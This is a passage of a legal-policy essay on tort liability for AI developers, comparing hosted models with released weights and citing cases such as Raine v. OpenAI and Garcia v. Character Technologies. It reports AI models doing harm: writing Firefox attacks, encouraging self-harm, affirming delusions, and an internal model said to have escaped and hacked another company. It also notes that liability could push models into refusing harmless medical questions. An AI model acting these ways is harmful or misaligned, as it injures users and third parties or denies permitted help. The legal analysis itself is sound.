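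Ramakrishnan replies that the developer could have chosen not to release the model. A court can treat the release as careless even if nothing could have made the model safer. In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), a case about a diet drug, the Pennsylvania Supreme Court held that a company breaches its duty of care if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. Better warnings would not excuse the sale. In *Bolton v. Stone* (1951), a cricket ball hit a woman standing outside the ground. Lord Reid, one of the British judges, said that if cricket created a substantial risk there, "then it should not be played there at all."

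Both cases support the principle, but neither makes a claim over released weights easy. The woman in *Bolton* lost because the judges thought the risk was too small. The test in *Lance* would also be hard to meet, because it requires a product to be too harmful for anyone to use, and that hardly describes a general-purpose model that helps millions of people. A claimant would have to rely on the broader idea behind both decisions, that an activity's risks can outweigh its benefits even when the person doing it is as careful as possible.

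Ramakrishnan accepts Weil's point about driving. If a truck driver takes a longer route to the shops because it is prettier, few judges would let a jury call that negligent, even though the extra miles endanger pedestrians. But he attributes this to social norms, which accept ordinary driving and don't similarly accept releasing an AI system with a serious risk of unpredictable harm. Under California's standard jury instruction, people are negligent if they do something a reasonably careful person would not do, with no distinction between care and activity.

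He also found no lawsuit in which an AI developer had argued that its model's dangerous behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent. In each case, the developer argued that it had taken reasonable precautions. OpenAI did so when the family of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide, sued over his conversations with its chatbot. However, the main lawsuits he discusses concern hosted chatbots that allegedly misbehaved, so they are weak evidence of how a court would treat a criminal's use of a downloaded model.

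Ramakrishnan is probably right about what negligence law allows, but Weil could still be right about what many judges will do with it. A company's decision to publish a model is a single deliberate act, usually with a written record, so a court can examine it more easily than a driver's choice of route. Judges can still avoid deciding whether publication was negligent by ruling that the developer owed no duty, an option the Restatement suggests they consider when a claim attacks the manufacture of a product as such. Ramakrishnan himself raises the possibility that judges should often dismiss misuse claims early, though he doesn't argue that developers' exposure should be minimal and calls the right balance a difficult question. If judges dismissed most claims over published weights, the result would be close to the one Weil predicts.

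### Paying all the costs and receiving part of the benefits

Ramakrishnan's other objection to strict liability would apply even if Weil were right about the courts. A model might teach programming so well that a beginner learns enough to break into a cryptocurrency wallet and empty it. Under a general rule of strict liability for misuse, the developer would have to pay for the theft simply because its model taught programming well. The same model may have taught thousands of honest programmers, but the developer receives only a small part of the value of their skills.

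A developer facing strict liability has a reason to withhold useful output. A hosted service might refuse to discuss safe and unsafe doses of a common medicine because a few users could harm themselves with the answer. Under negligence, the developer pays for that harm only if giving the information was unjustified, at least when courts judge correctly.

With released weights, the developer can't adjust the answers later, so liability mostly affects whether it publishes at all and what it trains the model to do beforehand. Suppose the invented developer has tested its model well and claimants can trace every loss. Its choice then depends on the rule:

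| Rule | Release brings outsiders 30 | Release brings outsiders 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence, if courts examine only the testing | Releases | Releases |
| Negligence, if courts also examine the release and judge it correctly | Hosts | Releases |
| Strict liability for hosting and release | Hosts | Hosts |
| Strict liability that ends when the weights leave the developer | Releases | Releases |
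| Better choice for society | Hosting | Release |

Only the broad version of negligence gives the right result in both cases, and only because the table assumes a court that knows the benefits and harms. Strict liability is too cautious in the right-hand column, and narrow negligence is too permissive in the left-hand one. Too much caution is the smaller mistake if a catastrophe is plausible, but it does more harm when the model adds little to what criminals can already do.

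In *Powell v. Fall* (1880), after sparks from a steam engine set fire to a haystack, an English judge said that a machine whose earnings don't cover the harm it does "ought to be suppressed." Ramakrishnan thinks the general argument, that an activity should stop if it can't pay for its damage, relies on an idealised view of markets. For example, liability has probably driven some vaccines off the market even though they did far more good than harm.

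Weil would keep strict liability and reward benefits to others separately, through grants, tax credits and prizes. In his view, letting AI companies ignore part of the harm they cause is a badly aimed subsidy, because it rewards dangerous work as much as useful work. Shavell has also recommended combining strict liability with subsidies.

Ramakrishnan answers that a general subsidy wouldn't change how a model treats a particular request. Even a generously subsidised developer would still pay for each injury, so it would want its model to refuse to write code that might hurt someone. Only a subsidy for particular capabilities in particular circumstances would help, and he doubts that a legislature could design one. This argument is stronger for hosted services than for released weights, because releasing weights is a single large decision that a government could reward with one payment, if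 it could work out the amount.

Legislators could instead limit strict liability to dangerous capabilities. This would exempt the programming teacher but not a model that designs new pathogens. Ramakrishnan finds the boundary hard to draw. An AI system that attacks a power grid by itself seems abnormally dangerous, but the answer is less clear for one that finds flaws in complicated code, or in simple code. GLM-5.3 illustrates the difficulty. It worked out how to attack Firefox by reading the browser's patches, and people who defend software need to understand patches too.

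Even a clearly dangerous capability may sometimes be worth publishing. If attackers already have strong hacking models, another open one may help defenders more than it helps criminals. Ramakrishnan cites the US government's cybersecurity agency, which reported in 2024 that security experts generally agreed that publishing defensive tools does more good than harm. He also says it is an open question how AI models affect the balance between attack and defence. Tools from 2024 are weak evidence about models that can write a working attack on their own, so a court in 2026 would need evidence about the particular model.

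Weil replies that outside benefits justify weaker liability only if full liability would destroy more benefit than harm and there is no better way to reward those benefits. Where a developer can make a model much safer without making it much less useful, strict liability mainly pushes it to do so. Developers have many ways to do this with a hosted service but fewer with released weights, because filters and account checks aren't part of the download. A developer considering a release can reduce misuse most reliably by withholding the weights from everyone. So Ramakrishnan's worry about lost benefits and Weil's worry about danger that no known precaution removes both apply more strongly to released weights.

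### Objections to developer liability in general

Some critics would rather not hold developers liable under either rule, or would wait before doing so. Frazier (2025), in *We're Not Ready for AI Liability*, argues that judges and state legislators lack the tools to apply AI liability consistently and fairly, and that it is too early to rely heavily on tort law while the technology and the norms around it are still developing. Lyons (2025), in *The Risks of AI-Specific Liability Regimes*, argues that special penalties for AI would favour rich companies over start-ups and nonprofits.

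Weil draws the opposite conclusion from the same uncertainty. A regulator has to decide in advance how dangerous AI is, which people disagree about, while a court waits until someone has been hurt. Frazier's point about expertise is a bigger problem for negligence than for strict liability, because a court applying strict liability has to decide what caused the harm but not how a careful AI laboratory behaves.

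Dean Ball, who writes the newsletter Hyperdimensional, warns in *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* that tort claims could end the software industry's dynamism. He would let AI companies and their business customers divide the risks by contract, perhaps with AI systems negotiating the terms, and protect the companies from tort claims in return. One of his readers objected that the hard cases involve injured strangers, who have no contract with the developer. Ball suggests that the contracts could also compensate outsiders. That might work for a hosted service, whose customers have accounts and insurance, but it would do little for the accounting firm if the thief had downloaded the weights anonymously. Ball also says that his scheme probably wouldn't cover catastrophic risks alone, and he doubts that liability does much to make managers prepare for them.

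Andrew Ng, a computer scientist, objects to making the developer of a general tool responsible for what others do with it. In *Blenders Versus Bombs*, he argues that governments should regulate applications, such as a blender or a bomb, rather than the underlying technology, such as an electric motor. He was criticising SB 1047, a bill that could have made developers liable if someone used their models to cause, for example, $500 million in damage. He wrote that no developer can guarantee this won't happen, and that the bill would stifle open-source developers in particular.

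The point about guarantees is a stronger objection to strict liability than to negligence, which requires only reasonable care. Ramakrishnan calls it indefensible that developers should have no liability for foreseeable misuse. The comparison with a motor also understates what a modern model does. Someone who wants to turn a motor into a bomb still has to design and build the bomb, whereas GLM-5.3 itself wrote the attacks on Firefox.

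Hosting and release would also differ under Ng's distinction. A company that offers its model through its own chat app has built an application, so it would remain responsible for the app. A company that publishes only the weights has supplied a technology, and responsibility would pass to whoever turns it into an application, including a thief who downloads the model and uses it directly.

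## How running the service adds duties and evidence

A developer that hosts a model keeps making decisions about it for as long as the service runs, whereas one that publishes the weights makes its last important decision on the day of publication. An injured person can sue over any decision the developer makes while running the service.

Suppose the thief in the Firefox example used Z.ai's hosted service, and an automatic filter flagged the account for writing attack code two weeks before the theft, but nobody at Z.ai followed up. The accounting firm could argue that Z.ai should have closed the account, that it should have tightened its filters once it learned of such attacks, and that its records prove it knew. If the thief had downloaded the weights instead, the firm could still challenge Z.ai's decision to publish them, but it could not make these other arguments.

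A developer that wants to avoid lawsuits therefore has a reason to give up control. How strong that reason is depends on whether courts expect more of a company that stays involved with its product, and on how much the records help claimants.

### Warning and updating after a sale

Product law has concentrated on the moment of sale, because that is usually when the manufacturer loses control of the product. Smith (2013), in *Proximity-Driven Liability*, describes how this began to change. The Restatement's 1998 volume on product liability included a duty to warn after a sale, and more than thirty American states have adopted some version of post-sale duties. Under the Restatement, a reasonable seller gives a later warning if four conditions hold. A host meets them more easily than a developer that has released the weights:

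| Condition | Hosted service | Released weights |
|---|---|---|
| The seller knows, or should know, of a substantial risk | Its logs and filters may reveal the risk | It relies on its own research and outside reports |
| It can identify people who need the warning and probably don't know of the risk | It has its customers' account details | It may not know who holds a copy |
| It can reach them, and they can act on the warning | It can send a message through the app or API | It can post a notice on the download page |
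| The risk justifies the cost of warning | A message costs little | A notice costs little, but finding every user may be impossible |

The Restatement's drafters thought monitoring products in use would usually be too burdensome for sellers. Smith replies that many companies now do it anyway for commercial reasons.

A warning would help a hospital whose model sometimes gets doses wrong, but it wouldn't stop the thief, who already knows what the model can do. Z.ai would have to change the model or cut off access, and courts have been much less willing to require those steps than to require a warning. In 1999, an Illinois court objected that a duty to recall and refit old products would make manufacturers guarantee that everything they had ever sold met current safety standards.

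The three leading cases that recognise a duty to update all come from aviation, where manufacturers keep advising customers about maintenance and operation. Even a critic of the duty, cited by Smith, accepts that the cases follow a pattern in which the duty applies only if the danger is too great for a warning to be enough and the manufacturer can find the product's users and regain control of the product. A host can always find its users and regain control of its model, but a developer can't regain control of weights it has released.

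Updates can also change the date as of which a court assesses what the developer knew. For released weights, that date stays fixed at publication. For a subscription product, Smith suggests that each update may count as a new sale, so the court would consider what the company knew at the last update rather than at the first purchase. A host that changed its model in November could not then defend itself by arguing that nobody knew about a danger in January.

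A duty to update could lead manufacturers to sell products that they can't update. Smith recognizes this risk, but adds that courts might eventually treat the lack of remote updates as a design defect. If courts applied that rule to AI, developers could be liable for giving up control of a model, which would remove much of the advantage of releasing weights. The rule would also threaten every open-weight model, including harmless ones, so a court would probably want evidence that updates could have prevented a serious danger.

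### Control as a source of responsibility

Smith uses "proximity" to mean how much a seller knows about its products, their users and their uses, and how much access to and control over them it has. He expects a seller's duties to grow with its proximity, and to include duties to people whom its customers injure. In a 2005 Tennessee case, petrol station employees pumped fuel for a visibly drunk driver, who then crashed into someone. The court held that the station owed the victim a duty of reasonable care.

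Someone who lends a dangerous object is responsible largely because they can still decide who uses it. Selling it outright or giving it away is less likely to create this kind of liability, because the owner gives up that power. Hosting a model is more like lending, and publishing its weights is more like a gift. Smith makes an exception for companies that keep some control through licence terms. A victim could use that exception against a developer whose open-weight licence bans criminal use, but the argument would be weak because the developer has no practical way to enforce the ban against an anonymous thief.

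Other parts of the law have also tied responsibility to control. Some early American rulings made websites that moderated users' posts more liable than those that did not, and the EU's new product liability law holds manufacturers responsible for some defects that arise while a product is still within their control.

Dries Buytaert, the founder of the open-source project Drupal, argues in *Responsibility follows control* (2026) that developers should answer for testing and release, product builders for the permissions they give a model, and users for deliberate misuse. The Drupal project, for example, isn't responsible for a fraudulent website that someone builds with its code, but it does have to handle reports of security flaws properly.

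Tying liability to control works well when the amount of control is fixed. But an AI developer chooses how much control to keep, so a rule based only on control lets it choose its own liability. Buytaert partly addresses this by holding developers answerable for the decision to release a model, and he accepts that the release of a catastrophically dangerous model could be the last moment when anyone had meaningful control. The rule then depends on courts' willingness to examine that decision, which Weil and Ramakrishnan disagree about.

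### Harm from switching a service off

A host can also cause harm by using its control over the service. In *The Internet of Torts*, Crootof (2019) studies companies that remotely alter or deactivate internet-connected devices. Some car lenders, for example, disable a vehicle days after a missed payment, and drivers have reported that their cars shut down while idling at an intersection. She proposes that companies should owe users and bystanders a duty not to interfere remotely unless it is reasonably safe.

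The duty would be stricter where more harm is likely. A company that deactivates a pacemaker may kill the patient, whereas deactivating a fitness tracker only annoys the owner. Crootof would also demand more care when a company makes a change for its own benefit than when it is trying to protect users.

A developer that hosts a model might be sued for withdrawing it too abruptly, as well as for leaving a dangerous model running. Suppose a hospital uses a hosted model to decide which patients to see first, and the developer retires the model with a day's notice. If the replacement ranks patients differently and someone dies waiting, the family might sue the developer for withdrawing the old model. A hospital with a downloaded copy could have kept using the old model.

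These duties are still mostly proposals. Crootof argues that contract terms and narrow readings of tort law currently protect companies that interfere with their customers' devices. An AI company's terms of service may similarly protect it from its customers' claims, but they don't bind third parties such as the accounting firm.

### When liability encourages control

Smith also describes an opposite effect, in which a company that is unsure how its product will perform, or how courts will treat it, may want more control to limit the risk. American makers of small aircraft sold tens of thousands of planes between the 1940s and the 1970s, and many were still flying decades later. By the mid-1980s, the industry was selling fewer than a thousand a year, and those sales had to pay for lawsuits over all the old planes. By contrast, a company that provides a service can retire an old version, and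 its subscribers' payments help cover the costs of the version they use.

Liability for old products gives AI developers a reason to host, since a published model may cause harm for years without bringing in any money. Aircraft makers worried about old planes because investigators can usually identify a crashed plane from its wreckage. But a developer has less to fear from old weights if nobody can show that a particular attack used them.

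### *Raine v. OpenAI*

The best-known lawsuit over a hosted chatbot shows how the service's records are used. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that August, with claims including negligence and product liability.

According to the family's complaint, as reported by Tech Policy Press, Adam mentioned suicide 213 times and ChatGPT mentioned it 1,275 times. OpenAI's systems allegedly flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm content, 181 of them with more than 50% confidence and 23 with more than 90%. The family also alleges that OpenAI could have identified and stopped dangerous conversations and directed Adam to help (Los Angeles Times, 2025). The parents thus argue that OpenAI should have acted partly because it could see the danger.

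According to Courthouse News Service, Adam's parents say that OpenAI's moderation tool gave the last image he uploaded a self-harm risk score of 0%. A claimant with the full record can use the flagged messages to argue that OpenAI ignored warnings, and the score to argue that its detection was poor.

A flag from a filter may not count as knowledge, since no employee may have read it. Smith discusses a criminal case in which the judge told the jury to treat the combined knowledge of all a bank's employees as the bank's own. It is unsettled whether a civil court would also count the output of an automatic filter. The family could more simply argue that a careful company would have had people or systems respond to the flags.

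OpenAI used the same conversations in its defence. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) reports the main points of its answer, filed on 25 November 2025. OpenAI said that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told it he had had suicidal thoughts for several years before he used it. It argued that the full chat history showed ChatGPT did not cause his death. It also quoted messages in which Adam described reaching out to people he trusted, according to MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025). LexisNexis reports that OpenAI also blamed misuse and unauthorised use, and said the complaint had quoted the chats selectively.

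If Adam had used a downloaded model on his own laptop, his parents might still have found the conversations there and used them to show what the model wrote, but they could not have shown that the developer received hundreds of warnings while he was alive. Their case would have been about how the developer trained and tested the model and whether the developer should have released it.

Ramakrishnan discusses a similar case, in which a user dies by suicide after a developer fails to install readily available monitoring that would have detected strong signs of distress. He thinks the developer should face a real possibility of liability, though perhaps with a high bar before such a claim reaches a jury. Several developers now have such monitoring. As it becomes normal among hosts, they will find it harder to argue that reasonable care doesn't require it. No one can expect the same monitoring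 from a developer whose model runs on other people's machines.

*Raine* is still pending, and no court has yet decided whether its allegations are true. A number of lawsuits over ChatGPT and mental health are now coordinated in a single California proceeding, and OpenAI says that the plaintiffs' lawyers plan to file more. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, count eight suits by state attorneys general and five by private plaintiffs in one week of October 2026. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents plaintiffs, announced three negligence suits that week, one of them over the death of a 15-year-old. In another October case, parents allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for their daughter to come off her anti-seizure medicine (Law360, *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*).

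All of these lawsuits concern a hosted service. This is only weak evidence that hosting attracts claims, because ChatGPT has so many users that it would probably attract most of the lawsuits under any liability rule.

### Tracing an attack to a model

The accounting firm has a harder problem than the Raines, because it never saw the thief's conversations. It first has to find out which model the thief used. If it suspects Z.ai's hosted service, it can ask a court to order Z.ai to search its logs for the attack code that investigators found on the firm's computers. A match would identify the account and show when the thief asked for the code. If the thief ran a downloaded copy, the requests and answers stayed on a rented machine, and the attack code doesn't identify the model that produced it. The firm may never learn which model it was unless the police seize the thief's files.

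The firm then has to show that the model made a difference. A log can show whether GLM-5.3 wrote the whole attack or only explained a line of code that the thief could have looked up. Without a log, expert witnesses can only estimate what the thief could have done alone.

Finally, the firm must show that Z.ai's carelessness made a difference. If the carelessness was a failure to close a flagged account, the firm must show that closing it would probably have prevented the theft, even though the thief could have opened another account. If it was the decision to publish, the firm must show that the thief would not have succeeded with another model. Weil sees this requirement as a reason for strict liability, because AI models are so opaque that it may be impossible to show, for example, that a skipped safety test would have revealed the fault.

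Logs aren't always enough to trace misuse. A thief can use a stolen account or divide the work among several services, and a host may have deleted its records. Some people also use open-weight models through a cloud company, which may keep its own logs. Still, tracing is likely to be easier on average when the developer runs the model.

Ramakrishnan concludes that the need to prove causation gives developers an incentive to release weights, even though release makes misuse more likely. This incentive exists under both negligence and strict liability, but under negligence, a court is also more likely to find a developer careless if it chooses the riskier form without a good reason. Strict liability doesn't offset the incentive in this way because the developer's reasons don't matter.

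The invented developer's figures show the size of this counterweight. When 90% of its hosted losses can be traced, the developer hosts under strict liability only if claimants can also trace more than about 47% of the losses from released copies. Under negligence, if a court would find hosting careful and release careless, that threshold falls to about 17%. The developer then pays no damages for hosting, which is worth 80, while release is worth 90 − 60q, where q is the share of losses from released copies that claimants can trace. Negligence therefore removes much, but not all, of the advantage of being untraceable. If claimants can trace only one loss in ten, release is worth 84 against 80 for hosting, and the developer still releases the weights.

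### Easing the burden of proof

Courts sometimes relax the rules on causation when those rules would defeat a whole group of people with good claims. Ramakrishnan gives several examples. If a manufacturer failed to warn of a danger, many courts presume that the victim would have followed a warning. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), a case about an overdose of a prescription drug, the court held that a jury may infer causation when a careless act made a certain kind of accident more likely and that kind of accident then happened. In *Gardner v. National Bulk Carriers* (1962), a ship's captain did not try to rescue a sailor last seen more than five hours before anyone missed him. Nobody could prove that a search would have saved him, but the court made the shipping company pay full damages.

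Judges are most generous in this way when there is strong evidence of carelessness. Ramakrishnan counts this as an advantage of negligence over strict liability, under which a court might have no finding of carelessness to rely on.

In *Haft v. Lone Palm Hotel* (1970), a father and son drowned without witnesses in a hotel pool that had neither a lifeguard nor a warning sign, though the law required one or the other. The California Supreme Court made the hotel prove that this violation had not caused the deaths, partly because a lifeguard could have said what happened. Someone harmed by a downloaded model could similarly argue that the developer removed the evidence by publishing the weights. But the hotel had broken a safety law, so that person would first have to show that publishing the weights was careless.

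These rules mainly help a claimant who knows which company to sue. They don't help the accounting firm find out whether the thief used GLM-5.3 or a rival model.

### Market-share liability

*Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980) concerned DES, a drug that doctors had given pregnant women to prevent miscarriages. Some of their daughters later developed cancer, but many companies had made DES to the same formula, and decades later the daughters could not tell whose pills their mothers had taken. The California Supreme Court allowed a daughter to sue the makers of a substantial share of the DES that her mother might have taken. Each company then had to pay a part of the damages equal to its market share, unless it proved that it could not have made the pills her mother took.

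Suppose three open-weight models could have been used to write the thief's attack, and they account for 50%, 30% and 20% of the relevant use. Their developers would pay $2.5 million, $1.5 million and $1 million of the accounting firm's $5 million loss. No developer's payment would match the harm its model caused in that one attack, but over hundreds of attacks each would pay for roughly the harm its model caused, if its share of use matched its share of harm.

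Under this rule, a host with complete logs would have an advantage because it could search them to show that the attack did not come from its service. One company left the *Sindell* case in a similar way, by proving that it made no DES until after the plaintiff was born. A developer of a downloadable model could not prove that the attack did not come from its model. If the payments matched the harm, the invented developer would pay the full 60 for release under strict liability, so it would choose to host.

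Market-share liability would be hard to apply to AI, though. DES pills were interchangeable, while one open-weight model may be far better at hacking than another. A developer that had removed hacking material from its training data would pay as much per user as one that had not, so developers would have less reason to remove it. Downloads are also a poor measure of use, since one download can serve a million people or none, and altered copies circulate under other names. In *Hamilton v. Beretta* (2001), New York's highest court refused to apply market-share liability to handguns, partly because guns are not identical and their makers had not all created the same risk. Courts would probably have similar doubts about AI models.

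### Marks that identify a model

Technical methods could instead help a victim identify the model directly. With a watermark, the program that picks each word of the model's answer slightly favours a secret pattern, which a detector can find later. A host runs that program and can watermark every answer, but someone who downloads the weights runs their own program and can leave the pattern out. Code is also hard to watermark, because there is often only one sensible way to write the next line.

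A fingerprint is part of the weights. For example, the developer might train the model to give a strange answer to a secret question. If a suspicious service gives the same answer, it is probably running that model or a descendant of it. This could help the accounting firm after the police found the thief's copy, but not while the firm has only the attack code, because investigators need a running model to query. Whoever holds the copy may also be able to weaken the fingerprint by training the model further.

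Developers could keep better records of where a model came from, such as which earlier model someone altered and who uploaded the result. Those records would help divide responsibility among known companies. They would not show what an anonymous user did with the file, so they would not fully replace a host's log.

### Less testing and fewer records

A company can also be reluctant to create records that would help victims. Ramakrishnan points out that a company's safety research may give claimants evidence that its product causes harm and that the company knew about the risk. That knowledge can expose the company to punitive damages, which courts award on top of compensation to punish especially bad conduct. In other industries, regulators counteract this reluctance by requiring makers of cars, chemicals and household products to test their products or report hazards. Ramakrishnan thinks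 the problem may be worse in AI, where there is much less regulation of this kind, although recent state laws require some safety protocols.

VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Behind the Curtain*, expect AI companies' lawyers to press for less candour in public, because the companies that warn most honestly create the most evidence that they foresaw the harm. They also give the opposing view that a record of warnings and precautions may help a company show it tried to protect people.

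Hosts and open-weight developers both face the incentive against testing before launch, but the incentive against monitoring after launch particularly affects hosts. Suppose better monitoring would reduce the annual harm from the invented developer's hosted service from 20 to 19, but would also let claimants trace all of the harm to the service instead of 90%. Under strict liability, the developer's expected damages would rise from 18 to 19 even though the harm had fallen, so it would not install the monitoring. Under negligence, if a court considered the monitoring part of reasonable care, the developer would owe 18 without it and nothing with it, so it would have a good reason to install it.

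Ramakrishnan doesn't think negligence fully solves the problem, since a thorough record can still help the plaintiff. He prefers regulation, with government bodies or neutral experts checking that developers investigate the risks. Hosts' logs could also help with that oversight.

A host can't safely protect itself by avoiding knowledge of how its service is misused. In a 2011 patent case, the US Supreme Court held that a company has knowledge of a fact if it believes the fact is highly probable and deliberately avoids confirming it. Smith thinks courts could extend this to injury claims, and suggests that a car system that lets drivers turn off speed reporting might count as deliberate avoidance. A host that switched off its alerts after employees noticed criminals on the service would be in a similar position. Deleting ordinary conversations after a month to protect users' privacy would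 be much easier to explain.

Publishing weights would be harder to treat as deliberate blindness. The developer chooses a form of deployment in which it will never see misuse, but it can usually point to other reasons for this choice, such as helping researchers or attracting customers to its cloud. A claimant would need evidence such as an internal email that recommended publication because the company would then have no logs.

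### Logs in a host's defence

A careful host may benefit from its records. If Z.ai had closed the thief's account within an hour of the first flag, the log would show a prompt response, and it might also show that the service had refused to write the attack. OpenAI is using Adam Raine's conversations this way by pointing to the times ChatGPT told him to seek help. This defense requires OpenAI to discuss a dead teenager's private messages in court, and its *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) acknowledges that such cases involve private information that needs sensitive handling.

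Logs are more useful to a careful host under negligence, where evidence of care can defeat the claim, than under strict liability, where that evidence can at most protect the host from punitive damages. Under strict liability, logs help with the main claim only if they show that the model wasn't involved or made no difference. A careful host therefore has less reason to keep detailed logs under strict liability, and less reason to prefer hosting.

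## Product liability: sale, service or free release

A claimant who can sue under product liability may not have to prove that the developer was careless. Under a California jury instruction quoted by Ramakrishnan, the claimant must show that the product's design was a substantial factor in causing the injury. The company must then prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks.

Product liability applies only if the item is a product and the defendant sold or distributed it commercially. A developer can defeat a claim on either point before the court considers how careful the developer was.

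A company that sells subscriptions to a hosted model is plainly in business, but it can contest product liability by arguing that it provides a service rather than a product. A weights file looks more like a product because everyone receives the same finished copy, but a company that gives the file away can argue that it sold nothing.

### The American definitions

American courts often follow the Restatement's 1998 volume on product liability. Section 1 applies to anyone "engaged in the business of selling or otherwise distributing products" whose defective product harms people or property. Section 19 defines a product as tangible personal property distributed commercially for use or consumption. Other things, such as electricity, count if companies distribute them and people use them in much the same way. Services don't count, even when a business sells them.

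Section 20 defines selling and distributing. A seller transfers ownership in a commercial setting. Other distributors include companies that lease products and companies that give them away to promote the products or some other business. A shampoo company that hands out free samples is therefore a distributor.

This leaves open whether software is a product. When the definition is unclear, the Restatement directs courts to the reasons for strict liability. Sharkey (2024), in *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, lists these as mass production and marketing, the difficulty of proving negligence, deterrence, and the manufacturer's ability to spread losses. She thinks courts should treat AI as a product because the same code reaches so many people and can harm them on the same scale.

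The Restatement also compares mass-market software to goods and custom software to a service. Sharkey says ChatGPT therefore resembles a product, while an AI agent fine-tuned on one law firm's documents may be more like a service. Published weights would also resemble a product, at least until somebody adapts them for a particular client.

### Rulings on information and software

In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people became severely ill after eating mushrooms they had picked with the help of an encyclopedia. A federal appeals court held that the ideas in the book were not a product. It distinguished the book from aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products because pilots use them almost like instruments. Sharkey notes that someone has since been hospitalized because an AI system misidentified a mushroom, and asks whether the system's answer was more like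 the chart or the book.

In 2023, two California courts disagreed about whether social media platforms are products. A state court held that they were not, partly because a product is static and each user's experience of a platform differs, but it let negligence claims proceed. A federal court examined the platforms' features one at a time and found several of them similar enough to tangible products to be treated as products. In 2025, a Missouri appeals court held that Lyft's ride-hailing app was a product. A Florida court had already reached the same conclusion in a case where a Lyft driver hit a pedestrian, largely because Lyft was in the best position to control the app's risks.

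The state court's reasoning would be less of an obstacle to a claim over released weights, because a weights file stays the same until someone alters it. The Florida court's reasoning fits a hosted model better, because the developer can still change the model.

### *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide after long conversations with a chatbot hosted on the Character.AI app. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Google and the app's developer, Character Technologies. Character Technologies argued that strict product liability did not apply because the app was software rather than a tangible good, according to Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*. On 21 May 2025, the court refused to dismiss the case.

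In a suit against Google and Character.AI over a teenager's suicide, the judge held that the chatbot app was a product for claims about defects in the app rather than "ideas or expressions within the app" (Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*). For example, a missing age check would be a defect in the app, while a cruel sentence from the chatbot might count as expression.

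This distinction could make released weights harder to sue over than a hosted service. Weights come without an age check, a report button or a screen design, so a claimant has fewer design features to challenge and may have to base the claim on what the model wrote. If a business has built an app around the weights, that business is responsible for the missing age check.

*Garcia* has limited authority because it is one trial judge's ruling at an early stage, when the court assumes that the claimant's allegations are true. The parties settled in January 2026 with no admission of liability in the court filings (Fortune, 2026), so no appeal court ruled on the point. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, on Eric Goldman's blog, warns that such early wins may give claimants false hope, but Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026) treats the ruling as a sign that courts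 are extending the federal social media approach to AI. Another court may address the question through the product liability claims in *Raine v. OpenAI*.

### One developer, four choices

Even if every court accepted that AI models are products, much of what developers do with them would fall outside product liability. Ramakrishnan shows this by comparing different ways a developer might use a model.

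If a developer sells hosted access, courts that follow *Garcia* would probably apply product liability to flaws in the service. A subscriber doesn't buy the model, but some states already apply product liability to companies that lease goods. A host can also cause harm without any defect in its product. If an automatic filter flags a criminal's account and an employee carelessly ignores the flag, the model and the filter have both worked as designed, so the victim would have to sue for negligence.

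If the developer instead releases the weights for commercial advantage, it is less clear whether product liability applies. Alibaba's free Qwen models, for example, bring customers to its cloud. Such a release is similar to the shampoo samples, and Ramakrishnan thinks product liability arguably applies.

Product liability almost certainly doesn't apply if the developer has no commercial motive. In one example, a teenager downloads a published model, which encourages the teenager to self-harm because the developer didn't test for this behaviour. The family can still sue for negligence, but the claim will fail if the court decides that the developer owed no duty of care.

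Finally, the developer might keep the model to itself. In another example, a developer uses an unreleased model as a sales agent on internet message boards. The model agrees with a stranger's psychotic delusions about his brother, and the stranger attacks the brother. The brother can't bring a product liability claim because the developer hasn't sold or distributed the model. In-house use can still do serious harm. Ramakrishnan notes that one company's internal model has already escaped and hacked into another company.

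These boundaries give a developer some reason to make a release look charitable, but a genuinely charitable release is expensive. Suppose the law made the invented developer pay for all the harm its products cause, and claimants could trace every loss. Hosting would be worth 60 and a commercial release 30. A release without commercial motive would carry no product liability, but the developer would have to give up whatever part of the 90 came from its other business. It would prefer that release to hosting only if it kept more than 60 of the 90. It might still gain a better reputation and easier recruitment, but a court could treat those as commercial advantages too.

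### The hobbyist

Courts could extend product liability to every release, whatever the motive. Ramakrishnan warns that this would make the wrong people liable, because product liability covers everyone in the chain of distribution as well as the manufacturer.

He imagines a developer that releases a model without commercial motive. The model has a design defect: it tells users where to find tall buildings even after they show clear signs of being suicidal. A hobbyist downloads it and builds it into a small app that anyone can use online. It may be fair to hold the developer liable for a resulting death, but it seems much less fair to hold the hobbyist liable without fault. But if a developer with no commercial motive counts as a distributor, so does the hobbyist.

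A court could make an exception for hobbyists, but Ramakrishnan thinks a series of such exceptions would make the law unpredictable. This objection may be too strong, because Section 1 already requires a defendant to be "engaged in the business" of selling or distributing, and a company that regularly publishes models is much closer to that description than a hobbyist is.

### Why Ramakrishnan relies on negligence

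Negligence applies to all four choices, and also if the developer carelessly gives a dangerous model to an outside tester whose staff include a thief. Ramakrishnan therefore thinks product liability can supplement negligence but not replace it.

He also worries about the questions jurors must answer in product liability cases. Under California's instruction on defective design, they consider whether a safer alternative design was feasible and what it would have cost. But nobody designs a model's weights individually. If the real complaint is that the developer tested too little, jurors would do better to consider how a careful developer would have tested.

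Sharkey argues that claimants can use evidence about testing and training data in a product liability claim. Ramakrishnan agrees but thinks the focus on design still distorts how important that evidence is. Claimants in many states can bring both product liability and negligence claims, although courts don't always let jurors treat them separately. In *Lambert v. General Motors* (1998), a California court said that General Motors could not have been negligent in designing a car if the design was not defective.

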